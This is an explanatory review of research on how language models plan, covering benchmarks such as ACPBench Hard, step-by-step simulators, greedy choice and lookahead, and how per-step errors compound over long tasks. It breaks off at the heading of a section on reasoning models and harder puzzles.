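An invalid plan rarely shows what went wrong. The model may have misjudged which actions were legal, lost track of what they changed, or chosen legal actions that didn't lead to the goal. ACPBench, from a group at IBM, tests these skills one at a time. Its first version used yes/no and multiple-choice questions, but a planner has to come up with actions without a list of options. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses open questions for the seven original tasks and adds an eighth task, choosing the next action. It has ten questions per task in each of 13 domains, or 1,040 in all. The domains include Blocksworld,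 Logistics and a ferry that carries one car at a time. A program checks every answer, running a classical planner where necessary.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three OpenAI models got right. The newest, GPT OSS 120B, is a reasoning model from 2025 with public weights.

| Task | What the model must give | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is legal now | 25 | 44 | 0 |
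| Progression | Every fact that a given action changes | 78 | 89 | 79 |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 68 |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become legal | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Validation | The position of the first impossible action in a faulty plan | 62 | 26 | 70 |
| Justification | A shorter plan, made by deleting one or two needless actions | 54 | 46 | 5 |
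| Landmarks | A fact that must become true at some point in every plan | 29 | 56 | 49 |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal closer | 55 | 80 | 78 |

o1-preview did best at working out the resulting state, with 89%, and at choosing the next action, with 80%. It scored 66% or less on everything else. This looks like a model that handles single steps well and has trouble with anything that depends on the wider problem.

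Some of the low scores have other causes. An applicability answer counts only if it lists every legal action and no others. o1-preview did this on all ten Blocksworld questions but on none of the ten from AlfWorld, where a state has 66 legal actions on average. In the validation task, positions count from zero, and 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one, some too high and some too low. GPT OSS 120B scored zero on applicability, but it can almost certainly identify legal actions, since it names a good one 78% of the time. More likely, its answers hit the length limit or came in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Kokel and colleagues limited it to 4,000 tokens per answer and the other models to 1,000. The limit may also explain why DeepSeek R1, which writes long chains of thought, got only 36% on next action.

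Even correct answers can be weak evidence of planning ability. In the action reachability task, 9 of o1-preview's 16 correct answers were "None", for questions where every action can become legal. Another 4 recognised that a block can't be stacked on itself or unstacked from itself.

### Scoring a next action

Kokel and colleagues define progress by the length of the shortest plan. Let $h^*(s)$ be the number of actions in the shortest plan from state $s$, and suppose the model's chosen action leads from $s$ to $t$. The answer scores 1 if the action is legal and

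$$h^*(s) - h^*(t) = 1,$$

and 0 otherwise. At the start of the three-block problem, the goal is six actions away. Unstacking C leaves five, so it scores 1. Picking up B leaves seven, so it scores 0.

Under this rule, even an action that leads to a valid plan can score 0. In one of the ferry questions, the ferry is empty at port 1, car 3 has to go from port 1 to port 0, and car 0 has to go the other way. The only correct answer is to load car 3. Sailing to port 0 to fetch car 0 is also a sensible start and leads to a valid plan, but it scores 0 because the ferry could have taken car 3 along.

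If a model always passed this test, software could find a shortest plan by asking the model for an action, carrying that action out, and repeating until it reached the goal. Choosing the next action is therefore as hard in general as optimal planning. It looks easier because a model can get a particular question right by luck or by a rule of thumb.

Guessing succeeds more often at choosing the next action than at producing a whole plan. A model that picked at random from the legal actions would be right about 24% of the time on average across the 13 domains, with a range from 3% in AlfWorld to 49% in Visitall, where an agent has to visit the squares of a grid. A random sequence of ten actions almost never solves a problem. Accuracy also varies widely between domains, which the averages don't show. In Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, o1-preview got one question in ten right,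 compared with two in ten for random choice.

Comparing scores across benchmarks can misleadingly make whole plans look easier than single actions. o1-preview solved 98% of the plainly worded Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, which ask for whole plans, but answered only 8 of ACPBench Hard's 10 Blocksworld next-action questions correctly. The comparison is unreliable because PlanBench accepts any valid plan, while ACPBench Hard accepts only actions on a shortest path, and ten questions are too few for a precise figure.

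Choosing a single action is also harder at some points in a problem than at others. On a larger set of next-action questions, DeepSeek V3, a model without reasoning training, was generally less accurate when the goal was further away, although its accuracy rose at longer distances in two domains. So part of the effect of plan length appears even when a model has to choose only one action.

### One planning ability or two?

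In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that scores on ACPBench Hard are uneven because its tasks draw on two different abilities, only one of which improves as models grow. They favor this over the simpler explanation that some tasks are harder than others.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties from a table of right and wrong answers. Their "students" were language models, each tested with different amounts of room to reason. In the simplest version, each model has one ability $\theta$, each question has one difficulty $b$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The version that Huang and colleagues prefer has two of each:

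$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first factor and a 10% chance on the second will answer correctly less than 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues also tried adding the abilities together, which lets one compensate for the other, but this predicted answers barely better than a single ability did.

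The first ability, which they call operational reasoning, covers judgements about single actions and their immediate effects. It matters most for the applicability, progression and validation tasks. The second, structural enumeration, covers what can and can't be reached from a state, and matters most for landmarks and the two reachability tasks. Choosing the next action falls between the two, which makes sense because it requires both a legal action and some idea of where that action leads.

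The following figures are estimates of how much each ability changes with model size and with the method of answering, compared with answering directly:

| Change | Judging single actions | Judging what is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought plus files for notes | +1.97 | −1.19 |

An increase of 1.81 would raise a 50% chance on that factor to 86%. On the second ability, chain of thought had a slightly negative effect and size had almost none. If this holds generally, it explains why models can suggest sensible actions and still fail to produce plans. Larger size and chain of thought would make models better at each step, but no better at predicting where the steps lead.

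The evidence for two abilities is weaker than the table suggests. The choice between the statistical models is based on 27 combinations of language model and answering method. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the way the benchmark divides its tasks may have helped produce the split between the two abilities.

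A bigger limitation is that they tested only open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with at most 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that larger models may reason about structure differently, and Kokel and colleagues' results suggest that this is likely. Between GPT-4o and o1-preview, the reachability score rose from 32% to 66% and the landmarks score from 29% to 56%, while the progression score rose by only 11 points. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the large gains in reachability and landmarks would be surprising if this ability barely improved.

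Huang and colleagues then tested whether models fail because they can't list what is reachable. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts, computed by a conventional planner, its reachability score rose from 57% to 70%. With an incomplete list, the score fell to 37%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

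So the model could use a correct list better than it could make one. But the complete list didn't help with landmarks, where the score went from 54% to 52%, and it raised action reachability only from 7% to 10%. Even on reachability, the model failed 30% of the questions, although the answer was usually just a fact missing from the list. (Very long lists were replaced with summaries, which may explain some of this.) Failing to enumerate is therefore only one of this model's weaknesses. On the more local tasks, using a chain of thought, it scored 93% on validation, far above o1-preview, but 76% on progression and 39% on applicability, both below o1-preview, though one only slightly.

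Huang and colleagues also point out that the second group of tasks gets much easier when a model only has to judge a suggested answer. Accuracy on action reachability rose from 3% with open questions to about 63% with yes/no questions. But random guessing gets 50% of yes/no questions right, so it could account for most of that improvement.

### The same tasks, one action or all of them

Sun and colleagues avoid many of these problems by using the same tasks for both tests. Their benchmark consists of requests that a digital assistant might get, such as working out a restaurant bill from photos of the table and the menu, rather than problems written in PDDL. It also supplies a set of software tools. In the whole-plan test, the model has to lay out the full chain of tool calls before seeing any results. In the single-action test, it sees the correct earlier calls and their results, then chooses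 the next call.

| Model | Single action | Whole plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 81.0% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 80.0% | 7.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 72.3% | 14.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 27.7% | 46.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7% | 15.7% | 53.0 points |
| Average of all 12 models | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.9 points |

Every model did better at choosing the next action than at producing a whole plan. Scores also varied far less between models on single actions (60% to 87%) than on whole plans (12% to 81%). A test of single actions alone would miss most of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

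The stronger models' accuracy also falls much less as plans get longer. On the benchmark's full set of 1,109 whole-plan tasks, GPT-4o solved 36% of those that needed up to five steps and 4% of those that needed more than 20. GPT-5 solved 78% and 75% of the same two groups. The shortest and longest groups contain only a few dozen tasks each, but GPT-5's score stays between 73% and 78% at every length.

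Even with identical tasks, the two tests mark answers differently. When Sun and colleagues asked for the next three actions, GPT-5's score dropped to 67%, below its 80% for whole plans, which usually contain many more than three actions. Part of the reason is that a model has to choose the second and third actions without seeing the result of the first. The marking is also stricter for single actions. A language model judges the answers in both tests, but for single actions it is told to reject any vague or incorrect input to a tool. For whole plans, the models describe the inputs in words, and the judge decides whether the plan could work in principle. GPT-5's whole-plan score would probably be lower if the marking were equally strict.

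The single-action test is also easier because the model always continues from a correct history and never has to deal with its own mistakes.

Sun and colleagues also added up to ten irrelevant tools to some of the tasks. GPT-5's whole-plan score fell from 77% to 55%, and its single-action score fell from 85% to 79%. The judge counts any use of an irrelevant tool as an error, even a harmless one, and a longer plan has more steps where this can happen. Still, the result fits the idea that extra options reduce accuracy more when a model must make many choices without feedback.

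### Choosing actions in a simulator

A model that acts step by step in a simulator has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a simulator, PyPDDLEngine, and uses it to test Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On request, the simulator gives the exact current state and a list of the legal actions. The model chooses an action, sees the result, and can start again at any time. The test used 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions, with a three-minute limit for each.

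| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner (Fast Downward running LAMA) | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 |
| Haiku, acting step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 |
| Haiku, writing whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 |

Acting step by step solved only three more problems than producing whole plans, and with one run per problem, that difference could easily be chance. But the 63.7% success rate for whole plans includes retries. Whenever a plan failed validation, the software discarded it and asked for a new one until time ran out. The model typically needed two attempts on the problems it solved, and made 15 on the ones it didn't. Its success rate with a single attempt must have been lower, so this comparison understates the benefit of feedback. The step-by-step method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem.

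The step-by-step agent's frequent failures are more surprising. The simulator tracked the blocks, which GPT-4 had done badly in PlanBench, and in Blocksworld the next action can always undo a bad one. If a model chose well 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would finish a six-action problem in about ten actions on average. Persistent failure therefore suggests that the model makes the same wrong choice whenever it returns to the same situation, or that it stops too soon.

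Haiku sometimes stopped too soon. It declared that six problems had no solution, but it solved four of them when it wrote whole plans. Time was probably also a factor, since a separate exchange with the simulator for each action takes longer than writing out a list.

Göbel and colleagues think the simulator gave the wrong kind of feedback. It shows whether an action was legal and whether the goal has been reached, but not whether the model is getting closer. A programming agent gets more help from its environment, because a failing test shows where the fault is. They suggest that each of the simulator's replies include an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. This would be a good test of their explanation, and it would give the model the kind of information a classical planner uses to guide its search.

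Göbel and colleagues also found that Haiku's plans were often shorter than those from a version of LAMA that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. On the four problems that every method solved in one of the harder groups, LAMA's plans averaged 144.5 actions and Haiku's whole plans averaged 99.5. They take this as a sign that the model was recalling good solutions from its training data. That is possible, since the problems are well known, but a model that knew the unstack-and-rebuild recipe could also produce shorter plans than LAMA, which has no strategy specific to Blocksworld. They didn't test renamed problems, which might have helped to separate the two explanations.

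### Is step-by-step reasoning a greedy choice?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer a more general explanation for why good steps don't add up to good plans. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best at the moment:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is a score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, such as how plausible the action seems as a next step. The score may contain no information about what happens later.

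In the three-block problem, suppose the hand has already moved C to the table, so that all three blocks stand separately. The goal is A on B and B on C, and the score is the number of goal facts that are true. Stacking A on B and stacking B on C each make one goal fact true, so both moves get the same score. But if the hand stacks A on B first, it must later take A off to free B, and the whole plan then takes ten actions, four more than necessary.

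Wang and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much reward a greedy choice can lose. If the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$ in some state, they can construct a problem in which $a$ leads to a dead end with no reward and $b$ leads to a reward of any chosen size. Beam search, which follows several promising paths at once, can fail too, because for any fixed number of paths there is a problem with enough high-scoring dead ends to push out the best path at the first step. Looking ahead does help, and they prove that in some problems looking just one step ahead turns complete failure into the best possible result.

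Looking one action beyond the immediate choice isn't enough in the three-block problem. With the same score, a planner at the start finds that it can pick up B and stack it on C, which makes a goal fact true but buries A. If it unstacks C instead, the following action can't make any goal fact true. The planner therefore wrongly picks up B, and it would have to look six actions ahead, to the end of the shortest plan, to find that unstacking C is better.

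If the score were the true remaining distance to the goal, the greedy choice would always be right and there would be no need to look ahead. The theorems therefore show that choosing step by step fails when the score doesn't account for later steps, but not that a language model's choices have this flaw. A model that answers immediately may have it, but one that uses a chain of thought can try out several possible futures before choosing an action.

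The experiments support the argument for the models tested, mostly Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models without reasoning training. Wang and colleagues had the models answer questions by following links through a database of facts, and compared ordinary step-by-step choice with their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates sequences of up to three actions, has a language model compare the outcomes, and chooses one action based on the comparison. It then repeats the process from the new state.

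Wang and colleagues tested the methods on questions with built-in traps, which were first steps that looked attractive but led nowhere useful. Step-by-step choice took the trap 56% of the time, beam search 72% and FLARE 18%. The researchers chose the traps for their high immediate scores, so methods that follow those scores were bound to do badly. Their other test shows more convincingly that early choices decided the outcome in these tasks. When they forced every method to begin with a correct action, the differences in performance disappeared, and when they forced a trap, every method failed.

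FLARE also raised accuracy on ordinary questions. On the hardest of the three question sets, average accuracy across models rose from 59.8% with step-by-step choice to 71.8% with FLARE, and in one of the two agent systems Llama 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o without it, 73.9% to 68.6%.

Results from AlfWorld, a game about household jobs, complicate the distinction between reasoning and planning. An agent using the ReAct prompting method succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without outside search. Wang and colleagues class its thinking as partial lookahead. Training evidently gave this model most of the benefit that FLARE gets from explicit search.

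### Adding search from outside

If earlier-generation models could identify promising actions but couldn't search, pairing them with a search program should close much of the gap. Researchers have divided the work between the model and the program in several ways.

*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) introduced SimPlan, which uses a language model to rank the available actions. Conventional code tracks the state and runs a greedy best-first search. SimPlan clearly outperformed earlier planners that relied on language models.

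In LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed alongside their argument that models can't plan, the model writes the whole plan and a checker tests it. If the checker finds an error, the model gets a report and tries again. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, compared with about a third in one attempt. On the Mystery version, it solved only about 10%. A checker can reject bad plans, but it can't help much if the model never proposes a good one. Haiku showed the same limitation, making 15 unsuccessful attempts at the problems it failed. Göbel and colleagues also cite Stechly and colleagues, who traced the gains from such loops mainly to repeated attempts under a reliable checker, and much less to the content of the criticism.

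Criticism from another language model is less dependable than a validator. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro criticise other models' plans once before the models carried them out. On τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, but the average reward for doing the tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63 out of 1.

A third approach has the model write a program to guide a search, instead of choosing actions or producing plans. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models to write short Python programs that estimate the distance to the goal in a given domain. They had a model write several, tested each in a greedy best-first search on training problems, and kept the best. With these programs, the search solved many more new problems, including ones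 larger than the training problems, than it did with standard estimates that work in any domain.

A search program can solve small problems with almost any guidance, so success with SimPlan or LLM-Modulo may owe little to the model. The result from Corrêa and colleagues is more informative because they compared different estimates within the same kind of search, and the model's estimates led to more solved problems. Those estimates must therefore have captured something useful about what makes one state closer to the goal than another, in a form general enough for problems the model hadn't seen. That requires more than recalling old plans, although the knowledge may well come from the training text.

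How the outside program helps is harder to determine, because it applies the rules exactly, remembers every state, and goes back to neglected alternatives when a promising path fails. PyPDDLEngine gives some indication of which job matters, because it applied the rules for Haiku but left the model to decide when to go back and what to try instead. Haiku still failed on a third of the problems. For that model at least, an accurate picture of the current state wasn't enough, and it probably also needed to compare alternatives systematically.

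## Is the fall just small errors adding up?

If every action in a plan carries the same small risk of error, accuracy will fall as plans get longer, whether the model retrieves its plans, searches for them or follows a set procedure. So before treating the fall as evidence about how models plan, we need to know how much of it these accumulated errors can explain.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its mistakes are independent of one another, and it never corrects one. It completes two steps with probability $p \times p$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the task length at which its success rate drops to $s$, set $p^t = s$ and take logarithms, which gives $t \ln p = \ln s$. Steps come in whole numbers, so the answer is rounded up:

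$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. Here it is for four levels of step accuracy:

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 3 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 224 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,932 steps | 2,232 steps |

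Even a small error rate can make a long task likely to fail. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that language models are bound to fail on long outputs for this reason. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates his argument with a 1% chance of error per token, which gives a 100-token answer only a 37% chance of being right.

The same formula also gives reason for optimism, because halving the error rate doubles the 50% horizon, which is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ when $p$ is close to 1. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% takes the horizon from 69 steps to 139, and the next doubling needs only another quarter of a percentage point. Scores on a test of short questions would therefore rise more and more slowly while the length of the tasks a model could finish kept doubling.

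### Does the formula fit?

Small errors adding up don't explain o1-preview's Blocksworld results. The model solved 98% of the plainly worded PlanBench problems, whose shortest plans have 2 to 16 actions. Even if all of them had needed only two actions, which gives the lowest estimate of step accuracy, that accuracy would be about 98.9%. At that constant rate, o1-preview should have solved at least 64% of problems with plans of up to 40 actions, but it solved just under 24% of those that needed 20 to 40. Some of its plans may have been longer than necessary, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Its individual steps must have become less reliable as the problems grew.

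GPT-5 departs from the formula in the opposite direction. On the digital-assistant tasks of Sun and colleagues, it solved 78% of those needing up to five steps. By the formula, its accuracy per step is then at most about 95%, and it should solve at most 35% of tasks with more than 20 steps. It solved 75% of them. The longest group has only a few dozen tasks, but the difference is far too large to be chance. GPT-5 apparently failed because of something about particular tasks that had little to do with their length.

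Studies designed to measure the shape of the decline also give mixed results. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models without reasoning training and found that a $p^t$ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so a curve can look like steady compounding even when the error rate is changing. In one task, which required following a hidden chain of links by inspecting one at a time, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links. With steady compounding, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with sixteen links, but it succeeded in 13%.

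*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a smaller shortfall for Qwen3 30B. Compounding predicted that the model would solve 33% of tasks about four times as long as the short ones, and it solved 22%. But the ten models in that study averaged 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, so the decline had stopped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It suggests that long runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course.

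### A task with nothing to plan

To explain why step accuracy changes, Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying out those steps). A score for complete plans doesn't show whether a model failed at a long task because it never found a working plan or because it made a mistake while following one.

One experiment isolates execution with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" at 88 and "coach" at −31, the total is 57. If the next two are "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, the total becomes −39. The model is given both the plan (which words to add) and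 the knowledge it needs (their numbers), so any mistake is an error in execution.

The first test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. Accuracy of about 95.5% on every turn would give that result. Qwen3-32B started well above 95.5%, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

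A direct measurement confirmed this. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn, although this scoring didn't count earlier mistakes against later turns.

Sinha and colleagues also tested each part of the task separately. Models remained almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Models struggled most when they had to keep track of a changing state while doing something else. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in PlanBench.

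### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation got longer, or because it filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the conversation stayed about the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

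Both explanations are partly right. With a perfectly correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in the history, the models did worse, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system trained to continue text, since the most likely continuation of a page full of wrong answers is another wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a related effect on multiple-choice questions, where models often repeated wrong answers already in the conversation and became more confident after seeing them.

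With thinking mode switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Written reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to achieve this, because Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step still got worse as the planted errors increased. The Gemma 3 test is less reliable, though, since it is hard to plant a mistake in a written chain of thought without making the history contradict itself.

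Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the difference may arise because the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. In another of their experiments, which fits the second reason, models without reasoning training also lasted longer when they were given only the most recent turns.

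They also read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in a realistic task was a mistake.

### How many steps fit in one answer?

Sinha and colleagues next gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. These are some of the results for reasoning models, all from 2025:

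| Model | Steps in one answer at 80% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake every 9,750 steps. These results show that language models can carry out at least some long procedures.

Adding up a list is unusually forgiving, however, because the order doesn't matter. A model can add the numbers in groups and check each group separately. The researchers therefore also had models multiply chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Written reasoning made a large difference there too. Without it, models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

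### An error rate that grows with depth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found much shorter limits. In their main task, a model rearranges up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Success dropped to 50% at a depth of 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model.

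They replace the constant error rate with one that grows as the model works. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance of a mistake at step $d$ is

$$\epsilon(d) = 0.02 + 0.001\,d,$$

so it rises from 2.1% at the first step to 4.2% at the 22nd. Adding up these risks gives an upper limit on the chance of completing $m$ steps without a mistake:

$$P(m) \le \exp\left(-0.02\,m - 0.0005\,m(m+1)\right)$$

At 22 steps this comes to 50%. A constant error rate of 2% would have allowed 35 steps.

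Guo and colleagues also let the models call a search program that returns an exact solution. This is how GPT-4o did with and without it:

| Swaps needed | GPT-4o alone | With the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with the program. The program finds the swaps and keeps track of the items, so the model only calls it and copies out the answer. The comparison therefore shows how much a model gains by handing over the whole problem, but not which part it was bad at. Galanti (2026) reports in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* that letting models write and run their own code also removes most of the decline in step accuracy.

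Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. They argue that as the text gets longer, attention spreads more thinly and the model tracks the current state less precisely. They found that accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but they calculate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They also argue that training can't fix the problem, but they tested this on only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 0.9 points on the deeper problems after training on 5,000 worked solutions. *A model of errors in transformers* offers a related explanation, in which small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token.

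The horizons are approximate. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps versus 22), but it solved a smaller share of the problems deeper than 20 swaps. The reasoning models ran at medium or default effort, and Guo and colleagues treat those models' figures as minimums.

### Why 2,176 steps in one study and 31 in another?

The two studies used different success thresholds and mostly different models, and Guo and colleagues didn't test GPT-5. But both tested DeepSeek-R1, which added up more than 100 numbers at an 80% success rate and reached only 29 swaps at 50%. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences between the tasks.

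The prompt supplies every step of the running sum, and the model only has to track one number. In the swapping task, the model has to choose each swap and track the positions of up to 16 items, and one misplaced item can make every later step wrong.

Choosing the swaps doesn't require search. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the goal one step closer, so a model that follows this rule can solve every problem without comparing alternatives. The rule resembles the unstack-and-rebuild recipe in Blocksworld.

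Results from Guo and colleagues' other tasks suggest that keeping track was the bigger problem, at least for GPT-4o. In one task, the prompt supplies a sequence of inputs and the model follows a simple machine with up to 16 states through them, so it has nothing to choose. GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps, almost the same as its horizon of 22 swaps. A sample of 2,847 failed attempts from all the models and tasks also points to tracking problems. Of these, 35% went wrong by misplacing an item and 27% by applying the intended operation incorrectly. Only 11% got stuck in loops, which looks more like a failure to find a way forward.

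### When the same step fails every time

If mistakes are independent, asking the model several times and taking a majority vote can remove most of them. If a model is right 99% of the time on each step, two or more of three independent answers will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting on every step would therefore raise the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to complete over a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake.

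But voting made little difference when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma 3 12B on the running sum. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how voting can fail completely on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The prompt explained the best strategy, and the model made each move in a separate call, seeing only the current position, so it had no history of mistakes to imitate. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same wrong answer. With 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves, voting never produced a full solution. When the model also worked out several moves ahead and the system combined these overlapping predictions, the system solved the puzzle 76% of the time.

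Average step accuracy can hide this kind of failure. A model that always gets the same move wrong in a 195-move puzzle, and every other move right, has a step accuracy of 99.5%. The compounding formula gives it a 37% chance of finishing the puzzle, but its real chance is zero. The difficult moves also mostly differed between models, so they don't seem to be a property of the puzzle itself.

### Recoverable mistakes and dead ends

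The formula's most pessimistic assumption is that no mistake can be corrected. If one bad action ends the attempt, an agent that is 100 actions from its goal and chooses well 90% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of success. If a bad action only takes it one step further away and it can keep going, it is certain to reach the goal eventually, after 125 actions on average. If one in ten of its bad actions leads to a dead end and the others set it back one step, its chance of success is about 29%.

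Planning domains also differ in whether mistakes can be undone. In Blocksworld, the hand can always undo its last action, but a model that writes its whole plan in advance can't recover from an impossible action, because a single one makes the plan invalid. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls positions from which the goal is out of reach "trap states". *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where mistakes are reversible. A model with the same step accuracy in both should do much worse at Sokoban.

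A model also has to detect a mistake before it can recover from it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that reasoning models recovered from failures in their reasoning two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step work. On one of these benchmarks, a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models still recovered only 23% of the time.

Models find it harder to recover from a mistake when their history doesn't show it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over from agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. When a note explained the mistake and gave the right value, the new model got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When the researchers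 instead left the wrong value in the grid but rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right one, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%.

Removing past mistakes from the conversation cures self-conditioning, but it can do less for planning than for the running sum, because a misplaced block stays misplaced even after the mistake is deleted from the history. In the running sum, the mistakes exist only in the conversation, so deleting them there removes them entirely.

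### Failures that compounding leaves unexplained

Compounding errors best explain failures where a model has the right method but must apply it many times. Several of the planning failures in earlier sections don't fit that description.

Renaming is the clearest case, because it lowers scores without making the plans longer. The retrieval explanation is meant to explain why names matter so much, which the formula doesn't explain.

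Other failures don't come from execution errors. Gemini 3 Pro wrote some plans that reached the goal through legal actions but took more steps than necessary. More reliable execution would not have fixed the plans that o1-preview wrote for problems with no solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 still failed on many Blocksworld problems even when a simulator kept track of the blocks and let it undo any mistake.

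## Why did reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles, and was the test fair?

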